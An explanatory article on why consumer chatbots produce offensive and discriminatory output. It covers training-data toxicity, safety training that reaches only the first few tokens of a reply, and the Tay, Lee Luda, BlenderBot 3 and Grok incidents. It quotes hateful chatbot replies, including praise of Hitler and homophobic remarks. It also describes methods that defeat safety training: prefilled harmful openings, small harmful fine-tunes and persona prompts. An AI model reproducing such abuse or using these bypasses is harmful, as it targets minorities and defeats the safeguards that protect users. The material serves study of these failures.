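# Offensive and Discriminatory Output from Chatbots in Consumer Products

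## How a chatbot in a product takes on the faults of its language model

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Companies have built chatbots into social networks, search engines, companion apps, customer service and toys. Nearly all the recent ones run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Some of these products have insulted, threatened or demeaned people. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, tied "anti-white hate" to Jewish surnames. When a user then asked who could best deal with it, Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". Tufekci recounted the exchange in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, a New York Times column. Grok's language model produced that answer, not a person at xAI, the company that develops Grok, and any product that runs on a language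 model can fail in the same way.

Offensive output contains insults, slurs, threats, obscenity or praise of atrocities. Discriminatory output demeans people for the group they belong to, or treats them worse for it, even if the wording is polite. Grok's answer was both. A chatbot that politely advises women to ask for lower salaries than men gives output that is discriminatory but not offensive, and checking it against a list of swear words won't detect the problem.

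Offensive output is elicited if the user asked for it or provoked it, and unprompted otherwise. A racist joke told at the user's request is elicited, while a slur in response to a request for a recipe is unprompted. Many real exchanges are harder to classify, because a leading question or a hostile thread can provoke offensive output without quite asking for it. The distinction affects how much blame the product deserves and how to interpret tests, since many tests are designed to provoke such output.

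### The layers of a product

A chatbot product is built on a base model, which is a language model that has had its first training on text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. A base model continues the text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, and then on answers that have been scored, often by a second model called a reward model. Training on the scores favours the kinds of answers that score high. A company can also fine-tune the assistant, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to give it a house style.

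The system prompt comes next. It contains the product maker's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message, and it sets much of the chatbot's persona (its character, tone and attitudes). Tufekci describes system prompts as guidelines that nudge a model, unlike the exact commands of ordinary code, and measurements support this. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave assistant models 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw abuse. They scored the results with Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier (a program that scores text for abuse and flags what passes a threshold). The models' expected toxicity was 17.7% under a neutral system prompt and 13.5% under one that forbade toxic text.

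The context is all the text the model reads before it replies, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, earlier posts and search results. The user writes most of it in a private chat, but strangers write most of it on X. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) studied Grok's public conversations, in which several people may already be arguing when someone brings in the chatbot. Users got past its safety training without technical tricks, by giving it a persona or writing in the tone they wanted back.

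Last, a separate program called an output filter may check the reply and can block it before the user sees it. The filter can only block what it detects, and slurs are easier to detect than polite advice that treats people unequally.

Elon Musk's companies control all five layers of Grok, but most product makers build on another company's model. Which layers they control depends on whether they rent a closed model, which stays on its maker's servers, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy.

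| Layer | Rented closed model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model maker | Model maker trains it; product maker can alter it by further training |
| Post-training | Model maker, who may offer some fine-tuning | Product maker can add to it or undo it |
| System prompt | Product maker, sometimes on top of the model maker's own instructions | Product maker |
| Context | Product maker decides what goes in; users and third parties write much of it | The same |
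| Output filter | Model maker, product maker or both | Product maker, if it runs one |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between closed models, whose makers can monitor and filter inputs and outputs, and open models, whose defining difficulty is that anyone who downloads one can modify it at will. With either kind, the product maker starts from a base model that it did not train and whose training text it has usually never seen.

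### Why a base model can write abuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any context, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it.

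In training, the developer adjusts the model to give high probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a forum poster wrote a slur at some point in the text, a model that gave the slur zero probability there would incur an infinite penalty. A model scores best when it predicts abuse about as often as people wrote it, in the places where they wrote it. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) points out that this objective contains no explicit norms for the use of language. A model trained on toxic documents will learn some of the structure of toxic language "by design of the objective", in the words of *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

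The training text does contain abuse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran Perspective over the roughly eight million web documents on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, its 2019 model. About 4.3% of them, or roughly 340,000, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI had collected pages that Reddit users linked to, excluding a list of offensive Reddit communities. Even so, at least 40,000 documents came from links on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which it had banned.

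The 2020 paper "RealToxicityPrompts" measured how often language models produce toxic text. Its main experiment used 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale of Perspective, an automated scoring tool. Each sentence was cut in half, and five base models continued the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective rated about 77,000 of the openings non-toxic. For these, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 44% for the best model, 50% for GPT-3 and 60% for the worst. For toxic openings, it ranged from 82% to 90%.

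A 50% chance of at least one offensive reply in 25 tries works out to about 2.7% per reply if every harmless opening carries the same risk, since 0.973 multiplied by itself 25 times is roughly one half. Openings differ in risk, so the true average is somewhat higher. A few per cent per reply is still a great deal for a product that answers millions of people.

Some of the "harmless" openings still invited toxic text. Among those that drew strongly toxic text from all five models, many broke off at an opening quotation mark or at a phrase such as "full of". Even with no opening, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in a third of all sets of 25 tries. The toxicity scores are imperfect. When the researchers judged a hundred GPT-2 texts by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 80. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that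 merely mention a minority.

The earlier results came from raw base models, which few products now use. Newer work compares base models with their post-trained versions. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the same kind of prompts. The toxicity figure fell from 20.3% for the base model to 2.6% for the assistant version on harmless prompts, and from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic ones. Mistral 7B, a French model of similar size, showed the same pattern. The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages count toxic replies or average their scores, so the size of the drop is safer to rely on than the level.

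Other results on small assistant models also show that hostile prompts still draw toxic replies. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four Llama and Qwen assistants gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups that researchers use as a stress test. Kini and colleagues found that toxicity rose when assistants were trained further to reason step by step before answering, as developers often do. Training on worked examples of reasoning raised expected toxicity under the neutral system prompt from 17.7% to 41.9%, and the system prompt that forbade toxic text now made almost no difference (40.9%). Training that rewarded good reasoning raised toxicity to 31.4%. The further training was not intended to make the models abusive, but it weakened whatever had been limiting their abuse.

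### What post-training changes

When a developer trains a model on scored answers, it wants high scores, but it does not want the model to drift so far from ordinary language that it finds some gibberish the reward model happens to like. The standard compromise is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they part. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this problem has an exact best solution:

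new(y|x) ∝ base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the context and y is a complete reply. base(y|x) is the probability of that reply before the scored training, and new(y|x) is its probability afterwards. r(x,y) is the reward model's score for the reply in that context. β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model, so the smaller β is, the more the scores change the model. exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing by the total over all possible replies gives the actual probabilities.

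*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the result by finding the point where a small change in the probability of any reply stops improving the total. At that point, log(new/base) equals r/β minus a constant that is the same for every reply. Each extra point of score therefore multiplies a reply's probability by the same factor, relative to the other replies.

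Suppose the base model gives an abusive reply 2% of the time, that such a reply scores 3 points lower than the alternatives, and that β = 1. The abusive 2% is multiplied by exp(−3), or about 0.05, which gives it a weight of 0.001. The other 98% keeps its weight of 0.98. Abusive replies now make up 0.001/0.981 of the total, or about 1 in 1,000. If β were 0.5, the same score gap would reduce this to about 1 in 20,000.

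Post-training makes abusive replies rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so a reply that was possible before post-training remains possible afterward. Only an infinitely bad score could reduce its probability to zero.

How often the trained model is abusive also depends on the prompt. With the same reward model and the same gap of 3 points, a message hostile enough to make the base model answer with abuse half the time gets abuse from the trained model about 5% of the time. If the message makes abuse 99% likely in the base model, the trained model still gives it 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' figures for Llama follow this pattern, with a steep fall on harmless prompts and a partial one on toxic prompts. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proved a general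 version. Within its framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, and the chance rises with the length of the prompt. The theorem does not establish that an ordinary user will come across such a prompt, so it is more relevant to determined attackers than to everyday use.

The formula also works the same way whatever the score measures. If r is higher for replies that keep people chatting, and insults do so, the formula makes insults more common.

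Real training only approaches this solution. The formula covers training on scores but not the earlier stage, in which the model imitates examples. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training early. The worked numbers are best read as a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect.

### A few words deep

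Safety training mostly changes the start of a model's reply, which the probability of the whole reply doesn't show. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their safety-trained versions, using 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when it was forced to start each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

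The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who open with an apology usually go on to decline. A model can therefore pass most safety tests after training that teaches it little more than the first few words of a refusal. When the researchers compared the base model with the safety-trained version token by token, the probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

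Researchers also wrote the opening tokens of a harmful answer into the safety-trained model's reply and let the model continue. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over half. Fine-tuning the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples had a similar effect. After six small updates, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the opening tokens changed the most.

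One explanation for why a chatbot continues a harmful reply once it has started is its training data. Human writers do not produce examples in which someone starts to explain a crime and then stops. When the model learns from scores on its own replies, it soon opens nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so harmful openings rarely occur and are rarely penalized. A later paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), traces the problem to a training signal that is strong at the start of a reply and weakens further in. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that the training does not remove the base model's capacity to continue a harmful opening that is long enough.

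These experiments tested whether models would help with dangerous requests, so applying the results to insults and slurs is an inference, though a reasonable one. An abusive persona, or a thread in which everyone is already swearing, makes a chatbot unlikely to begin its reply politely, and the researchers created roughly the same condition by hand. Migliarini and colleagues also use the word "shallow" for what they saw in Grok.

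Several remedies have appeared since 2024. Qi and colleagues proposed training on replies that begin badly and then recover, and showed that this made a model more robust against some common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides safety training into stages. By its measure, the model suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as with the standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the score was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

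Another approach uses the model's existing ability to recognise harmful replies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. A simple test on the model's internal activity at that point separates harmful replies from harmless ones, and it becomes more accurate as the reply gets longer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies, so that safety no longer depends on the first words the user sees.

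*Beyond Safe Data*, published in June 2026, reviews the evidence and says that deep alignment "remains an open challenge". *ShallowDefend*, from October, still treats it as known that safety training in current models is shallow.

### Taking the abuse out of the training text

Developers delete some toxic text before training so that the model learns less offensive language and they have less to suppress later. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts the usual filters into those that block web addresses, look for listed words or use a classifier. All of them make systematic mistakes. For example, a page that discusses a slur may contain it without being offensive. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports findings that filtering for toxicity also removes dialects and mentions of minorities, so a measure against offensive output can worsen discriminatory output.

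Filtering toxic pages out of the training data can also make a model less capable. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on web text with increasing amounts of toxic content removed. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. When filtering left 61% of the data, question-answering scores fell by 2.7 on average, though some of that drop may come from having less text. Removing the *least* toxic 8% instead raised those scores by 1.7.

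The strongest challenge to filtering comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text, adding different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried to detoxify each model using several methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction that corresponds to toxicity while it writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is more toxic.

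| Model and treatment | ToxiGen, clean text only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean text only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untreated | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

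The 4chan text made the base model more toxic. But after every treatment, that model was less toxic than the clean one. The difference was small after training on good examples and large after DPO.

The reweighting formula cannot explain this on its own, because with the same scores and β, a more abusive base model should remain more abusive after training. But the formula assumes that training can raise or lower the probability of each reply separately, and a real network can do that only if it represents abusive text distinctly. Li and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and found that toxicity was easier to detect in the model whose training data included 4chan. A model trained on very little abusive text may represent it mixed up with other things, so that training against abuse suppresses those things too.

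How widely these results apply is uncertain, because the models were tiny by current standards and were trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens. The benefit from steering peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank at higher shares, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment. The gain also depends on the detoxification staying in place. If fine-tuning or a persona removes it, the product is left with the more toxic of the two base models.

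Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Safety Pretraining*, although they wanted safer training text and expected filtering to help. They measured how often a safety-trained model complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless maths problems. The rate was 38.8% with ordinary web text and rose to 43.8% with only the safest text. Adding harmful pages rewritten with explanation and context lowered it to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals then lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts on why certain behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the same idea directly to abuse, by having a model rewrite 4chan exchanges to remove the toxicity and keep their information about the world.

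Filtering training data works well for some kinds of knowledge, despite its poor record with offensive output. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text and found that their largest filtered model was as far behind in medicine as if it had trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues had similar success with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They speculate that the difference depends on what is being removed. Precise facts appear in a small number of documents, and a model that never sees those documents cannot easily work them out. Abuse requires no precise knowledge, so a model may learn enough to produce it from novels, court reports and arguments about racism. This explanation fits both sets of results.

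It is also unclear how much of a filter's effect survives later training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training, though the filtered text was discussion of AI, not abuse. Developers tend to combine filtering with later safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual and other unwanted content from the training text. It also describes how the developers then trained a separate model only for safety and merged its behaviour into the final model.

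## Tay, Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3: chatbots that learned from people's conversations

A chatbot can pick up abuse from web pages, from conversations with its own users, or from other people's messages that its maker collected. Tay, Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3 all failed in public between 2016 and 2022. The common explanation that hostile users, or trolls, taught them to be hateful fits Tay best. Lee Luda's replies came from private messages between strangers, and BlenderBot 3's model did not change while the public was talking to it.

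### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain people aged 18 to 24, and gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up". Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft gave only a general account of how Tay learned. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, that it would get "smarter" as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Abuse could have entered at any of these points. Public data can already contain abuse. A chatbot that learns from all its conversations can repeat one person's slurs to somebody else. If it only tailors its replies, people who write slurs may get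 slurs back, though on Twitter everyone can read those replies.

Many of the offensive tweets required no learning, because a user could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever came next. Microsoft has not made clear whether its engineers built this function in or Tay learned it. Repeating users' words does not explain the answer about the Holocaust, which was a reply to a question. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and later generated racially and politically charged tweets of its own. Those could have come from the public data, from what other users had written that day, or from earlier messages in the same conversation.

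Microsoft first told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March it published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), saying it was "deeply sorry" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing what had happened. It said it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had made "a critical oversight" that let "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploit a vulnerability. It also said Tay was an attempt to repeat the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China.

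In its apology, Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability, which could have been the repeat function, the way Tay learned, or a gap in the filters. Nor did it explain whether the attackers had changed Tay or had only prompted it to give bad replies. The remedy depends on which happened, because engineers can switch off a repeat command, but they have to retrain a model that has learned from abuse or replace it with an earlier copy. Filters did make Tay give safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, but nothing stopped its answer about the Holocaust.

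A week after the launch, Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, and Microsoft took it down again.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). In response to words such as "lesbian", Luda wrote "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy", according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). It also wrote that it would "rather die" than live with a disability, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot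 over hate speech*.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, investigated where Luda's replies came from, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. Scatter Lab had collected people's messages on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service, through its two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. It used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 people, to train Luda's model. It then put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database and programmed Luda to reply by selecting one of them.

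Luda selected its replies from a database of existing sentences, rather than composing them one token at a time as a language model does. The remark about lesbians was probably a sentence that a real woman had typed in a private chat. She may have been writing about lesbians, or about something else, such as insects. In a statement to The Korea Times (2021), Scatter Lab described the database as "independent, separate sentences" and said this protected privacy. But separating a sentence from its conversation also removes what it referred to, so a harmless sentence can become hateful when a model selects it as the answer to a different message.

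Scatter Lab had tried to prevent offensive replies with a list of forbidden words. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* that the list fell short because staff had drawn it from a six-month trial with about 2,000 people, while 820,000 people went on to talk to Luda. Even a much longer list might have missed the remark about lesbians, which contains no slur. When asked about private data, Kim also said that 19 of some 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics", but did not deny that Luda had made offensive comments.

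Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 12 January 2021. Three days later it said it would discard the database and the model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. In April the regulator ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that users could not have foreseen from this that their messages would go into a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with 22 first names still in them. The penalty did not cover Luda's remarks about minorities.

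Luda returned in October 2022 with a model that writes new sentences instead of retrieving old ones, a change Shin describes in *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab also replaced identifying details in the training data and introduced an abuse-detection program with penalties for users, according to Seungjin Lee in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Kim had told Chae that three people would check whether training data was discriminatory. The company rated 99.56% of a random sample of replies as safe, leaving about 1 in 230 that were not.

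Generating new sentences makes it much less likely that someone's private message will reappear word for word. But a model trained on hateful messages can still write new ones, so Scatter Lab had to rely on checking the data and detecting abuse to prevent hateful replies.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a public demonstration for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot worked. Meta started from OPT-175B, a base model whose training text included Reddit discussions, and fine-tuned it, largely on conversations by paid workers. The chatbot could search the web, copy a passage from a page and use it in a reply. An output filter checked each reply as well as the user's message, and the chatbot changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

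Meta planned to collect BlenderBot 3's conversations and ratings, then use them to train new versions in large batches. Fortune (2022) reported that the chatbot "learns from conversations it has", but Shuster and colleagues specify that the model "is not updated online". Until a new version was trained, a conversation could affect later replies to the same user, through the context and stored notes, but could not change the model.

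Within days of its release, BlenderBot 3 was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. Meyer (2022), in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, mentions its claim that American rabbis had advocated a "final solution" in 1940. This claim could have come from the model's training or from a web page it had just found. Users could click on a reply to see any search behind it, but Meyer does not say which it was.

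Joelle Pineau, the head of fundamental AI research at Meta, defended the release in a note added to the launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies "painful" to see but argued that developers need public demonstrations to build robust chatbots. Users had to acknowledge that the chatbot could make offensive statements and agree not to provoke them on purpose. Pineau also reported that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

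User flags understated how often BlenderBot 3 sent inappropriate messages. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample from the first three and a half months. The crowdworkers considered 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the rate from flags.

| Source of the figure | Chatbot messages covered | Judged by | Inappropriate |
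|---|---|---|---|
| Shuster and colleagues, small version | 15,088 | Users' flags | 0.04% |
| Shuster and colleagues, full version | 9,197 | Users' flags | 0.16% |
| Meta AI, 8 August 2022 | 260,000 | Users' flags | 0.11% |
| Xu and colleagues, August to November 2022 | 2.76 million | Users' flags | 0.10% |
| Xu and colleagues, same period | A sample | Crowdworkers | 1.1% |

Only 31% of users gave any feedback, so many bad replies went unflagged. Some flags were also doubtful, since the crowdworkers judged that 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate were good. If 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages were inappropriate over the whole period, it sent about 30,000 such messages, all of which had passed its output filter.

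The data was useful, as Pineau had argued it would be. After Meta retrained the filter on these conversations, its score for recognising unsafe messages in them rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The first score was low partly because the old filter had already missed the unsafe replies in the data.

### How far trolls explain the three failures

Much of what Tay posted repeated the words of hostile users. But their attack does not explain why Microsoft chose to let Tay publish strangers' words under its own name.

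Luda also had many hostile users. Some shared posts with titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave", and The Korea Herald described Luda as "taught hate speech". Kim rejected the comparison with Tay, saying that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations with users. The regulator's findings support this, because the messages in the database came from Scatter Lab's other apps, not from the trolls who could prompt Luda to produce hateful sentences. An ordinary user might well prompt one too, by mentioning lesbians.

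An estimated 60% of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate messages came in conversations with trolls. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which means at least two in a conversation of average length. About a quarter of conversations met this definition, although users had agreed not to provoke the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others. Multiplying those rates by the number of messages in each group gives about 19,000 inappropriate messages in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in the rest.

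The chatbot sent inappropriate messages at about four times the usual rate in hostile conversations, but roughly two in five of its inappropriate messages appeared in conversations that did not look hostile. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this division is crude, and the classifier will have missed some provocations. Users were still ruder than the chatbot. Even in the ordinary conversations, crowdworkers judged 4.8% of users' messages inappropriate.

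Tests without the output filter show that BlenderBot 3 could produce abuse before it had learned anything from the public demonstration. Shuster and colleagues gave several models hateful statements and ran a classifier on the replies. It flagged 42.6% of BlenderBot 3's replies and 69.8% of those from OPT-175B, which was given no examples to follow. In a separate test with harmless messages, at least one of three tools flagged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies.

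### Which routes remain open

Most current chatbots do not learn from users in real time. Their developers keep the model fixed between releases, so it cannot learn a slur from one user and repeat it to another an hour later. A user's slur can still affect later replies to that same user, as it could with BlenderBot 3.

Developers can still train new versions on past conversations, but the result depends on what they train the model to imitate. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on a small version of BlenderBot 3, using a reward model to score the replies. Training on users' messages lowered the share of good replies from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training on the chatbot's past replies, with the reward model marking which to imitate and which to avoid, raised it to 90.4%.

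The model trained on good and bad replies gave better replies overall than the original small model, but in the most hostile conversations it replied safely 59.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original. Xu and colleagues then added examples of the chatbot changing the subject in unsafe conversations, and others that discouraged it from doing so in safe ones. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%.

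Trolls can also corrupt the feedback. In a test reported by Shuster and colleagues, standard training led to an error rate of 4% when all the users were helpful and 31% when half were trolls. The best remedy was to consider each user's whole record as well as each message, since trolls tend to be repeat offenders. This reduced the error rate to 12%.

Scatter Lab now trains on users' choices in Zeta, an app for role-play with fictional characters. Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, reports that Zeta often shows users two possible replies and uses their choice to train the company's own model. One of its most popular characters is a school bully designed to swear at and mock the user. A user who chooses the crueller of two replies is using the app as intended, so a method for detecting trolls would not necessarily exclude that choice from the training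 data.

Companies can still train chatbots on private messages if they have a valid legal basis, such as consent. The Korean decision made it riskier to do so without clear consent, but messages used in full compliance with privacy law can still contain homophobic remarks.

BlenderBot 3's route to offensive output is the most widespread today, because many current products combine a pretrained model with web search. Strangers' text can still reach these chatbots just before they answer, through search results or, on X, through earlier posts in a thread. Grok copied the tone of such posts in July 2025.

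## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

X users question Grok by tagging its account in a post, and Grok replies publicly. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, Grok's developer. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee acting alone. In May and July, after Grok gave answers that included Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler, xAI again blamed instructions that it said Grok should not have been given.

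### The May replies

In mid-May, Grok began to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that killings of white farmers are organised. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes one user who asked whether a report about a pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok's reply did not mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", then added that South African courts had called it imagined.

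On 15 May, xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that models can react unpredictably to such instructions, especially if they conflict with others. Such a conflict seems to have produced the reply about the pitcher, which raised the claim, as the new instruction presumably required, and then gave the evidence against it, as one would expect from the model's training. Riedl added that if a prompt was the cause, xAI had not tested it enough.

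Also in mid-May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million murdered Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same reply it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. The Grok account blamed the same prompt change, but that explanation is weak evidence because a chatbot has no special knowledge of how its maker runs it. The blogger Mowshowitz repeats this point in *No, Grok, No*.

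xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. Neither measure prevented the July posts, because the instructions that xAI later blamed reached Grok through a change to other code.

### Musk's "improved" Grok

Musk wanted Grok to be less "woke". In June it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. That was true, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points out, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. xAI has not said whether it used any of them to train Grok.

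On Friday 4 July, Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly," but did not explain how. On 6 or 7 July (reports differ), xAI changed Grok's public system prompt, instructing it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and allowing it to make "politically incorrect" claims if it could back them up. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that xAI had also removed instructions to be cautious about X posts and web search results.

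Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. It told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI, interviewed in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), attributed the shift to the new prompt. The May prompt had only told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. But a user in the thread about Democrats, which Mowshowitz reproduces, said the published prompts had not changed. Either the published copy was out of date, or something else had already changed Grok's answers.

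Another exchange from those days was antisemitic. A viral post said that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and a user asked Grok what there was to know. Grok listed "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". When someone asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok named Jewish studio executives. Mowshowitz thought a very generous reader could still take this as a report of what critics claim. He places the exchange before the posts about Hitler, which matters for working out what caused them.

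### The sixteen hours

xAI put a further update live at about 11 p.m. on Monday 7 July in California, which was 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Warsaw. Polish users noticed the difference that morning, according to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a careers charity's video reconstruction of the incident. The day before, Grok had stated facts in a neutral tone and had not responded in kind to provocation. Now it agreed with an obscene remark about the politician Roman Giertych. It called the prime minister, Donald Tusk, a traitor, and insulted him and his wife in sexual terms. It also attacked Law and Justice, the party opposed to Tusk. In Turkish, it insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the country's founder.

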